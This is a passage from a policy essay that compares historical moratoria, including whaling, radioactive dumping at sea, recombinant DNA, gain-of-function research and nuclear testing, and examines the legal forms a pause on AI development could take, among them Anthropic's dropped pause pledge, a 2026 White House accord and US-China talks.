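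Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so scientists run the formula for a wide range of plausible values and give more weight to those that fit the surveys and catch records. They then set the limit at about the 41st percentile of the results instead of the median. In an invented example with evenly spread results, a good survey might give limits between 700 and 860, and scientists would choose about 766. A poor survey with the same average might give limits between 0 and 1,560, and they would choose about 640. If nobody has surveyed the stock for more than eight years, the limit starts to fall towards zero. Whalers who want a larger catch therefore have a reason to support better surveys.

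The committee tested the procedure on simulations of whale populations spanning a hundred years. Morishita (2013), a Japanese fisheries official, notes in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* that the procedure allows for environmental disasters and large errors in reported past catches. Morishita also cites a prominent member of the committee who thought that almost all the world's fisheries would have to close if held to the same standard. Some minke whale stocks were large enough to pass.

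This is probably the closest any pause has come to producing its own safety metric. The committee looked for a rule that would protect a stock even if the population estimates were badly wrong, so it didn't have to settle how many whales there were first. The 54 per cent threshold is a policy choice, but the rest can be calculated once the members accept it.

The metric did not end the pause. In 1993 the committee unanimously recommended the finished procedure, but the commission declined to adopt it. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned, writing that the reasons had "nothing to do with science". The commission adopted the procedure in 1994, but its members would not use it until they had agreed on observers and enforcement. Those talks broke down in 2005, after more than 40 meetings over more than ten years.

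The voting rule made this outcome likely. Caron points out that paragraph 10(e) called for a reassessment but did not require the members to approve the pause again, so lifting it takes a three-quarters vote. In 2006 the whaling countries and their allies won a 33 to 32 vote declaring the moratorium "no longer necessary", but they would have needed 49 of those 65 votes to change the catch limits. If renewing the pause had instead required a three-quarters vote, 17 opponents could have ended it.

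Morishita argues that anti-whaling governments went back on a bargain. He quotes the British delegation in 1981 as wanting "a moratorium and not a permanent ban", and Spain as calling the measure a temporary interruption. He writes that in the enforcement talks, whaling countries would accept one condition and their opponents would add another. But his own quotations show that some governments wanted more than a count of whales. The British also asked for proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" that some hunting could safely resume, and for better methods of killing, though a stock assessment cannot show whether a method is humane.

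Bowman (2008), in *"Normalizing" the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, is much less sympathetic to the whaling countries. He attributes the commission's early troubles to these countries' chronic failure to accept effective limits, which brought in the outsiders who stopped their whaling. The 2006 declaration claimed that opposing all commercial whaling, however healthy the stocks, is contrary to the convention's purpose. Bowman, a specialist in treaty law, thinks this would be hard to prove, partly because the convention allows the commission to change the limits but does not obviously require it to. He still thinks governments should discuss the declaration.

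The demand for observers was reasonable. Soviet fleets had killed well over 100,000 more whales than they reported, so someone had to check the catch records that the procedure uses. Enforcement seems to have been a real problem, though it was also a convenient reason for delay.

The pause never covered every country. Norway had formally objected by the deadline and resumed commercial whaling in 1993, while Japan hunted under an exception for scientific research. In September 2018 the commission rejected Japan's proposal to resume commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic and said it would calculate its catch limits by the method the commission's scientists had developed during the pause.

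### Dumping radioactive waste at sea

The London Convention of 1972 banned the dumping of high-level radioactive waste, such as spent reactor fuel, at sea, but let governments issue permits for less radioactive kinds. Greenpeace began a campaign against all such dumping in 1978, with support from several countries that did not dump radioactive waste themselves. At the convention's 1983 meeting, some members proposed a complete ban. The members voted for a voluntary moratorium while independent scientists reviewed the safety of dumping.

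*Sea disposal of radioactive wastes* (Sjoblom and Linsley, 1994) reports that a 1985 review panel found "no scientific or technical grounds" for treating sea dumping differently from other ways of disposing of the waste. The members generally agreed that the panel's report had not shown dumping to be either dangerous or harmless. The panel had compared the sea with the alternatives, but many governments wanted to know whether dumping did any harm at all, and it is hard to see what evidence could have proved that it did none.

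The members extended the moratorium and in 1986 created a second panel to consider the legal, political, economic and social sides of dumping as well as the science. The panel worked for seven years. According to Sjoblom and Linsley, none of the technical evidence it received indicated that dumping solid low-level waste properly had caused, or would cause, a significant radiological impact. But many participants had entrenched positions, and the panel's conclusions were so ambiguous that governments used them to support opposite sides.

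Sjoblom and Linsley were not neutral, because they worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which supplied documents to the panel and wrote the recommendations that defined proper dumping. Herzog and Parson had no such connection but give a similar account of the panel's evidence.

In November 1993 the members voted to ban all dumping of radioactive waste, effective 20 February 1994. Belgium, Britain, China, France and Russia abstained, and nobody voted against. Japan and the United States had switched to supporting the ban, although Japan, like Britain and France, still argued that it was a needless concession to public fears. News that Russia had dumped liquid waste in the Sea of Japan the month before the vote inflamed the debate. Russia at first refused to be bound by the ban, but withdrew its objection in 2005. The ban was still in force when the IAEA published its *Inventory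 of Radioactive Material Resulting from Historical Dumping, Accidents and Losses* in 2015.

Accounts differ on who kept dumping during the moratorium. Herzog and Parson name Britain and Russia, but they also write that Britain planned to continue and had to stop when its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. A table in Sjoblom and Linsley's article shows British dumping ending in 1982, the year before the moratorium. The British government most likely meant to continue but could not, although the table relies on official reports, and Britain sent the agency further records in 1997 and 1998.

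In 1991, an IAEA inventory gave 1982 as the date of the last known dumping by any country. Russia supplied the Soviet records in 1993, and the IAEA's *Inventory of radioactive waste disposals at sea* (1999) includes them, along with Russia's own dumping in 1992 and 1993. By Sjoblom and Linsley's figures, Soviet waste in the Arctic accounted for 90,152 of the 136,682 terabecquerels dumped by all countries, or about two-thirds. Most of the Soviet radioactivity was in reactors sunk before the moratorium began.

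For nearly the whole decade, the experts were assessing dumping without official records of the largest part of it. They may have been right that packaged waste in deep water at an approved site did little harm, but that finding would not apply to a damaged reactor in a shallow Arctic sea.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In 1972 biologists published the first experiments that joined DNA from different sources. Some of them worried that an altered organism might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. At their request, the US National Academy of Sciences formed a committee of about a dozen eminent scientists. In July 1974 the committee asked researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment until the hazards had been better evaluated "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread".

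The word "or" mattered because it meant researchers could resume without knowing how dangerous the organisms were, as long as they could reliably contain them in the laboratory.

Scientists, lawyers, officials and journalists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to work out how to assess the risks of recombinant DNA experiments. They sorted experiments into classes by estimated risk and recommended stricter containment for each higher class, borrowing many of the measures from laboratories that already handled dangerous germs. The lowest-risk experiments needed little more than careful ordinary practice, while the highest-risk ones needed sealed facilities, and researchers could add a biological barrier by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Experiments with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and those using more than ten litres of culture stayed on hold.

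The participants had not measured the risk of any of these experiments. They relied on judgement, and a minority strongly opposed restarting. Their conclusion took effect quickly because many of them had agreed to the pause themselves and wanted to get back to work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, held public hearings and issued guidelines in 1976. The guidelines were binding only on NIH-funded work, but all the other federal research agencies and most private firms adopted them.

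The resumed work supplied the evidence that was missing during the pause. NIH began revising the guidelines within months, as evidence accumulated that Asilomar had overestimated the danger. Herzog and Parson write that researchers have since done millions of experiments without a hazardous incident.

Starting with low-risk experiments to learn about riskier ones, as Asilomar's rules did, suits only some technologies. The early experiments had to be safe enough that the world could survive a mistake, and they had to reveal something about the riskier ones. Scher and colleagues doubt that experiments on superintelligence would meet either condition. Asilomar's rules also did nothing about misuse, because the owner of a sealed laboratory can still make a dangerous organism on purpose.

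### Gain-of-function research on viruses

In 2011 teams in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. Biologists call experiments that give a virus new abilities *gain-of-function* research. After an outcry, thirty-nine leading flu researchers paused their H5N1 work in January 2012, at first for sixty days and then indefinitely.

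The researchers' first stated purpose for the pause was to have time "to explain the public health benefits of this work". The others were to describe existing precautions and to let governments review their policies. None of these really set a scientific question. When the researchers announced early in 2013 that they would resume work in countries with approved guidelines, a risk assessment that NIH had called for was still unfinished.

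The flu researchers had ended their pause without measuring the risk, as the biologists at Asilomar had done, but this time another pause followed. Many observers thought a few insiders had dominated the discussion. In 2014 several supposedly secure American federal laboratories had safety lapses, and in October the government stopped funding gain-of-function studies on influenza, SARS and MERS. The funding pause affected only about two dozen experiments. The government also asked privately funded researchers to stop.

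The government asked how risky gain-of-function research was and what policy should govern it. It gave the job to a biosecurity advisory board and the National Research Council, and expected them to need about a year, but the pause lasted more than three. Consultants hired to assess the risk mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones, because there was too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate absolute risks with confidence. In 2016 the board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

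NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 and replaced it with a review. Before funding work likely to produce a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic virus, the Department of Health and Human Services would have a panel weigh the work's risks and benefits. The board's finding influenced this outcome by narrowing the work that needed attention, but it set no numerical threshold for safety, so the panel had to judge the safety of each proposal.

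The Covid pandemic revived the dispute over whether the review was strict enough. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a new policy. They had 120 days to write it and missed the deadline in September. The order covers research with certain outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if it could have significant consequences for society, and it leaves officials to decide what counts as significant. The pause continues until the policy is written, so scientists who want to restart have to wait, however strong their evidence of safety.

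### Why the findings rarely decided the outcome

These results may have occurred because the assessments were inconclusive, because the parties disagreed about values that no assessment could address, or because the people who benefited from the pause controlled the decision to end it.

| Pause | What the experts could offer | Who could end it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling | A tested method for setting safe catches | Three-quarters of voting members | Limits stayed at zero |
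| Sea dumping | No sign of significant harm, in an ambiguous report | The members, most of whom did not dump | Permanent ban |
| Recombinant DNA | Risks ranked by judgement | The researchers | Work resumed in graded steps |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | An unfinished assessment | The researchers | Work resumed, then lost federal funding |
| Flu, SARS and MERS, 2014–17 | A small category of worrying research | The US government | Work resumed with case-by-case review |

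Inconclusive science best explains the dumping case, where the report was ambiguous. But whaling limits stayed at zero despite the committee's unanimous recommendation, and the biologists at Asilomar restarted their work without any measurements. In these cases, a firm finding was neither sufficient nor necessary to end a pause. Assessments can still matter a great deal when people agree on what they are trying to prevent, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did when they tightened their limits.

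The evidence for a conflict of values is strongest in whaling. In 1994, the year the commission adopted the catch-limit procedure, it also created a sanctuary in the Southern Ocean where commercial whaling is forbidden "irrespective of the conservation status" of the stocks. That decision also needed a three-quarters majority. Morishita argues that the original moratorium must have been an ordinary conservation measure, since otherwise the sanctuary would have been unnecessary. The vote also shows that by 1994 most members were willing to support a ban that would remain in place whatever surveys found about the stocks.

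The members faced a more direct test in 2010, when the commission's chair and vice-chair proposed letting existing whaling continue openly for ten years in exchange for a large cut in the number of whales killed. Many anti-whaling governments refused. Their refusal is hard to explain if they mainly wanted to save whales, unless they doubted that the cuts would happen. It makes more sense if they objected to giving whaling official approval. Morishita blames campaign groups that raise money from the conflict and politicians who lose nothing by opposing whaling. Those incentives may exist, but he infers the motives from them without direct evidence.

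In the debate over human cloning, people who opposed it on principle argued from its risks. When scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, President Clinton gave a bioethics commission ninety days to consider human cloning. Its members called cloning a child morally unacceptable but had trouble agreeing on the ethical reasons, so they relied heavily on the health risks to the child. Herzog and Parson point out that such risks will probably decline as the science improves. A pause justified this way could meet its stated condition while most of its supporters still objected to the technology.

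Values are harder to separate from control, because people use their votes to get what they want. The 2006 whaling vote comes closest to separating them. In 1982, 78 per cent of the members voting supported the moratorium. By 2006 the majority had changed sides, with only 49 per cent voting against declaring the moratorium unnecessary, and the committee's scientists had long since finished their method. Catch limits stayed at zero because of the three-quarters rule, but the rule would have made no difference if the remaining opponents of whaling had been willing to accept the method.

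People can prolong a pause without a veto if they can defund the body whose assessment is needed to end it. In 1975 the US government lifted a pause on funding for research on human embryos and fetuses, but required an ethics board to review the proposals. The board's charter and money ran out in 1980, and nobody renewed them. Research funding stopped again because the rules still required the board's review. Congress replaced this accidental pause with an explicit prohibition in 1985. Anyone relying on a future assessment should therefore ask who pays the assessors and whether an opponent could cut off the money.

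The control explanation is weaker for sea dumping. The moratorium was voluntary, so Britain could legally have resumed at any time, and its government wanted to, but a trade union stopped it. In the bird flu case, the researchers had full control over when their pause ended, but they could not make anyone else trust the decision, and the US government imposed a new pause less than two years later.

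There are only a few cases, and most of the evidence for choosing between the explanations comes from whaling. Still, they give little support to the idea that parties can agree to stop, wait for a metric and then follow it. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how the metric will be used. Paragraph 10(e) could have specified that from 1990 the catch limits would be whatever the Scientific Committee's method produced, unless three-quarters of the members voted to keep them at zero. Some minke hunting would then probably have resumed in the 1990s. But the actual proposal would have failed if two of its 25 supporters had voted the other way, and more than two would probably have rejected a text under which whaling restarted by default. The vague wording helped the pause pass, but it also allowed the members to ignore the assessment.

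## Giving the pledge legal force

Norway can legally hunt whales despite the moratorium adopted in 1982 because the whaling convention lets any member escape a new limit by objecting within ninety days. The moratorium created a legal duty, but a country determined to keep hunting could opt out. Anyone drafting a pause has to ask whom each legal form binds and how a party can get out of it.

| Legal form | Whom it binds | Usual way out | Example |
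|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Withdraw, usually after giving notice | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Binding decision of a treaty body | Members that do not object in time | Object before the deadline, or leave the treaty | The whaling moratorium |
| Unilateral declaration | The state that makes it, if it meant to bind itself | Uncertain, but more than a change of mind | France's promise to end atmospheric nuclear tests |
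| Non-binding resolution | Nobody, legally | Ignore it and accept the criticism | The driftnet moratorium |
| Domestic law or licence condition | People and companies within a government's reach | Get the law changed, or move abroad | The American funding pause on virus research |
| Company policy | As a rule, nobody outside the company | Rewrite it | Anthropic's former pledge to pause |

The first four forms concern states and run from strongest to weakest. The last two concern companies and don't fit neatly into that order. A national law usually constrains a company more than a treaty constrains a government, because police and courts enforce the law. But the legislature that passed the law can repeal it, so other countries can't rely on it. A treaty binds governments, and it usually applies to companies only after their governments pass laws to carry it out. An international pause on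 AI would therefore need both a treaty and national laws.

### How France bound itself

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, to end French atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part in the case. The court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries' territory, but France tested again that summer and the next.

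In a series of public statements during 1974, the French president and his foreign and defence ministers said in various ways that that summer's atmospheric tests would be the last and that France would then test underground. In December the court ruled, by nine votes to six, that these statements had legally bound France to stop atmospheric testing. Since the applicants had wanted those tests to end, the court found nothing left to decide.

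Under the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), a public declaration binds a state if the state intends it to. No other country has to accept the promise or give anything in return. Judges infer the intention from the words and the circumstances, and they read the words narrowly when a state is limiting its own freedom. A state that has bound itself in this way can't reserve an arbitrary right to change its mind.

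France had never said that it was accepting a legal duty, so the judges had to infer that it meant to. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the judgments, points out that the judges avoided deciding whether atmospheric testing was illegal, and that France might well have ignored a ruling against it. The court held France to something it had already chosen to do, so the case is weak evidence that a court could hold a nuclear power to a promise it regretted.

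The same court was more cautious in 1986. The president of Mali had told a journalist that his country would accept an African commission's decision on its border with Burkina Faso, even if the line ran through Mali's capital. The court declined to treat this as binding because the two countries were already in talks and could have signed an agreement if they had wanted a legal commitment. France had no such option because it was addressing the whole world. After the 1986 ruling, two governments negotiating a pause can't safely rely on statements to the press to bind each other.

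New Zealand returned to the International Court of Justice in 1995. That June, President Chirac had announced "a final series of eight nuclear weapons tests" in the South Pacific, this time underground, according to the court's *Summary of the Order of 22 September 1995* (1995). Paragraph 63 of the 1974 judgment allowed New Zealand to ask the court to re-examine the situation if anything affected the basis of that judgment. New Zealand argued that its concern had always been radioactive contamination, and that underground tests might leak radioactive material into the sea.

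The court dismissed the request by 12 votes to 3. According to the United Nations' *Request for an Examination of the Situation*, the judges held that the 1974 judgment rested on France's promise about atmospheric tests, so only new atmospheric tests could affect it. One of the three dissenters was Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand whom the country had appointed as a judge for the case. In the *Dissenting opinion by Judge ad hoc Sir Geoffrey Palmer*, he rejected the majority's whole approach to the legal analysis. France carried out six of the eight tests, ending in January 1996.

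France had given up only a method, which did not rule out the harm that worried New Zealand. A pledge to limit a proxy for a harm binds its maker only on that proxy. If a government publicly promised to stop AI training runs above a certain size, the promise would not cover improvements to the models it already had.

### The geoengineering decision

People can also come to believe that a text is legally binding when its wording doesn't support that. In October 2010, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country has joined but the United States has not, met in Nagoya, Japan, and adopted a long decision on biodiversity and climate change. One paragraph calls for no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an "adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities" and the risks have been properly considered.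 It exempts small, controlled scientific studies.

Campaigners called this paragraph a moratorium, and many journalists and some governments still do. It has most of the parts of one, including a scope, an exception for research and a condition for ending, which is an adequate scientific basis that nobody has defined. But the paragraph belongs to a list that opens with an invitation to governments "to consider the guidance below" according to their national circumstances and priorities. A government that considered the guidance and rejected it would arguably have complied in full.

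The convention also gives its members' conference no general power to make binding decisions, unlike the whaling convention, which allows them for catch limits. Lawyers who give the paragraph more legal weight argue that a decision adopted by consensus can show how the members understand their existing duties, such as the duty to assess projects that may seriously harm biodiversity. That argument might persuade a court to read those duties strictly, but it seems too weak to turn an invitation into a prohibition.

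The decision has still had some influence. In 2012 a company dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off Canada to encourage plankton growth. Canadian officials investigated under Canada's law on dumping at sea, which gave them powers the Nagoya text did not. In January 2023, after an American start-up released reflective particles over Mexico, the Mexican government cited the decision when it announced that it would prohibit such experiments. A non-binding international text can make it easier for a willing government to pass a binding domestic rule.

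### Leaving a treaty

Weapons treaties usually let a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". The party must give notice and state its reasons, but it doesn't need the other parties to agree. So although a treaty is the strongest legal form on the list, a great power can often leave one once the notice period ends.

The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which tightly limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, saying the country needed defences against terrorists and hostile states that might obtain missiles. He did not accuse Russia of a breach. The treaty ended in June 2002, and the next day Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement to cut nuclear weapons that had never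 taken effect.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a country that withdraws to give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Other governments disputed this, and the treaty's members have never settled whether North Korea left lawfully. After North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it retract its withdrawal, but North Korea kept its weapons.

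Notice of withdrawal is useful if the other parties can act on it. Finke's four-month notice period for an AI agreement would fall between the three months of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the six of the missile treaty. A party remains bound during the notice period, so it would break the law by resuming training early, though it could still prepare to resume.

If a treaty has no exit clause but a right to leave is implied, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires at least twelve months' notice. The convention also covers two situations that could easily arise during a pause on a poorly understood technology.

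The first is *material breach*, which Article 60 defines as an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If a treaty has two parties, the innocent one may suspend or end the treaty. If it has more, the other parties may do so together. A single innocent party may also suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position. This rule suits disarmament treaties, where one party's cheating may endanger all the others, and it would probably cover an AI cap too. But the party claiming a breach needs evidence, and a party that just wants to leave has a reason to exaggerate it.

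States may invoke a breach and a withdrawal clause together. In February 2019 the United States accused Russia of building a missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It cited the alleged breach to suspend its own obligations immediately, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the treaty's exit clause. Russia denied the breach, but the United States could withdraw without proving it.

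The other situation is a *fundamental change of circumstances*, under Article 62. The circumstances that changed must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, the parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must radically transform what they still have to do. Courts almost never accept this argument. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected it when Hungary tried to get out of an agreement to build dams on the Danube. Hungary cited new environmental knowledge, among other changes, but the judges said such developments were not completely unforeseen.

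That ruling matters for a pause without a safety metric because governments that sign one know the science is unsettled and expect to learn more. They could hardly call later findings unforeseen. If research showed that a paused technology was harmless, Article 62 would probably not let a party withdraw, so the party would need an exit clause, a resumption condition or the other parties' consent.

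### A test ban that never took effect

A treaty doesn't fully bind anyone until it enters into force, and its drafters set the conditions for that. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications, as long as the ratifying countries accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the listed chemicals. It took effect on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after governments signed it.

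The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has a much stricter rule. All 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors or research programmes in the 1990s must ratify it before it takes effect. By late 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, but these included only 35 of the required 44, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran had signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

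The negotiators adopted this rule because Britain, China and Russia didn't want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. But India objected to the treaty and blocked agreement at the disarmament conference in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. The talks there ended without unanimity in August 1996, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international doctors' group. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. India could not veto the text there, but it could still stop the treaty from taking effect.

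Making a treaty's entry into force depend on every listed state ratifying is risky even if nearly all of them are willing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lists 44 such states. If each had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying and they decided independently, all of them would ratify only about 41 per cent of the time (0.98⁴⁴). At 95 per cent each, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. In reality the decisions are linked, since several governments are waiting for a rival to go first. The American Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, which gave the others an excuse to wait.

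The signatories still have some legal duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before ratifying, unless it makes clear that it doesn't intend to join. A nuclear explosion would presumably defeat the purpose of a test ban. But the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, and lawyers can argue over whether that ended the American duty.

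The nuclear powers refrain from testing mostly because of national moratoria, which have lasted surprisingly well. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. The doctors' group dates the French moratorium to 1992, but Chirac's test series interrupted it. India and Pakistan last tested in May 1998. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

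The American moratorium began as domestic law. In 1992 Congress prohibited underground tests after 30 September 1996, but the prohibition would lift if another country tested after that date. This condition for ending the pause was unusually clear, though it had nothing to do with whether testing was safe. India's tests in 1998 met it, and American restraint has since depended mainly on policy.

In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) noted that the Department of Energy handles nuclear warhead tests, and that later statements from other officials did not make clear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. American officials have since accused China and Russia of conducting very small secret nuclear tests, which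 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network might miss. Both countries deny the accusations.

Nobody had openly broken the moratoria by late 2026. In a September speech, *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball said that the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though he believed it was still exploring its options. In November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov urged nuclear-armed states to observe their voluntary moratoria strictly. According to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*, he thought it "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing. He also repeated that Russia would respond if anyone else tested.

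Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for the treaty, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that if one major power resumed nuclear testing, other states would very probably follow, including some that had never tested. One test could therefore end several moratoria. If the treaty were in force, other states would at least have a legal procedure to try before responding with tests of their own.

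The moratoria on nuclear testing show that a pause can last for decades without a treaty in force. They are a poor guide to how long a voluntary pause on AI would last, because AI companies expect enormous profits from building the next model, while the established nuclear powers have less reason to resume testing. Those powers can maintain their weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and Kimball argues that more tests by them would be technically and militarily unnecessary.

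### Anthropic's pledge and the White House accord

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not make its models safe enough for their capabilities. A version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

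Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that its tests had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Both reasons are plausible, but the replacement also has a measurement problem, because Anthropic itself decides what counts as a significant lead.

The company removed the pledge by rewriting its policy, and outsiders had no obvious way to enforce the old one. A regulator might treat a secretly broken promise as deception, but that is harder when the company changes the promise openly. A company could bind itself more tightly by signing a contract with an independent body that could sue it. Rivals could also sign contracts with one another, but agreeing to slow production may break antitrust law unless the government allows it.

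Seven months later, on 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit, although Trump described it as "morally binding".

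An outside auditor could find problems that a company would rather not discuss, and a board member who ignored the auditor's report would look bad if something later went wrong. But a company could set up every control on that list and keep training throughout. As a way of pausing AI, the accord ranks about equal to an ordinary company policy. Its advantage over such a policy is that six companies made the same promise in public, so each can complain if another breaks it. A law requiring evaluators and checkpoints, as Amodei proposes, would rank well above the accord.

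### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also begun to talk, but they have not agreed to stop anything. In late September 2026, each published its own account of a new dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which are worded almost identically, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI". Before the channel could carry legal duties, the two governments would have to agree on what it covered.

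Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that when Trump was asked in a television interview what minimal guardrails would involve, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions.

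Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, described a slightly firmer commitment. He said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that the agreement was unrelated to the countries' competition for AI supremacy. Days earlier, the American government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

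Neither statement would likely pass the test from the French case. A promise of unspecified guardrails contains nothing a court could hold a state to. The promise about military decisions has some content, but Bessent was describing in an interview what two presidents had agreed in private, and he said "should". The 1986 ruling on Mali also counts against both statements, because the United States and China can sign an agreement whenever they want.

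The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen is no firmer. It promises dialogue on nuclear risks but sets no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Binding terms or technical exchange

People who favour technical exchange think it can begin before the United States and China trust each other. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, says in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that an alert system requires only that both sides recognise shared vulnerabilities. Within months, the two governments could agree on named contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures, and these modest measures could help each find out what had happened before it assumed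 an attack.

Exchange between the two countries could also help them agree on a safety metric. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If American and Chinese engineers tested the same model and compared results, they would learn how far their methods differed and perhaps why. Without that comparison, a treaty might specify a bad test. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) favours starting with shared research and a way to define urgent safety concerns, to make it easier to keep humans in control of AI.

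In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American agency that maintains nuclear warheads, suggested a similar idea for nuclear testing. The United States, Russia and China would use radiation detectors to observe one another's small experiments, without needing the test-ban treaty to be in force. By October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

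Each side can take part in an exchange and still race. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the alert system was within easy reach, but that little would change "in terms of actually dialling back competition". A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

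Binding terms matter most when a promise becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's pledge was easy to keep until the company thought it might have to stop while its rivals continued. A government in the same position could drop a voluntary pause overnight, but to leave a treaty it would have to give notice or break the law. A treaty also outlasts the people who make it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump had about two years left in office. A company deciding whether to build a large data centre would give more weight to a ten-year treaty than to the two leaders' friendship.

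Binding terms take time to negotiate, and governments that expect a court or a rival to enforce every word will promise less. The nuclear test ban treaty's strict rule for entry into force also shows that seeking complete assurance can leave everyone with a weaker obligation than they might have had. If the United States and China had to wait for a complete AI treaty, the technology could change several times before they finished it.

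Two governments could sign a short binding agreement now on something they can already define, such as a ceiling on the size of AI training runs, while their engineers work on common safety tests. The danger is that they would set the ceiling too high to restrict either of them, much as France gave up atmospheric nuclear tests when it was ready to test underground.

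## Agreeing how compliance will be measured

A ceiling on training runs would restrain two rivals only if each could tell when the other had exceeded it, so they would need to agree on a compliance measure. That can take decades, even though it sounds much easier than agreeing on a safety metric. In 1958, American and Soviet negotiators began looking for a way to check on each other's nuclear tests, but no treaty with an agreed way of measuring underground tests came into force until 1990.

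### The Conference of Experts

Fallout created the first demand for a test ban. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Both superpowers soon accepted that they should discuss a ban, but the Soviet Union wanted to stop testing first and arrange controls afterwards, while the United States wanted the controls first. Richards and Zavales (1996) follow this argument to 1963 in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*.

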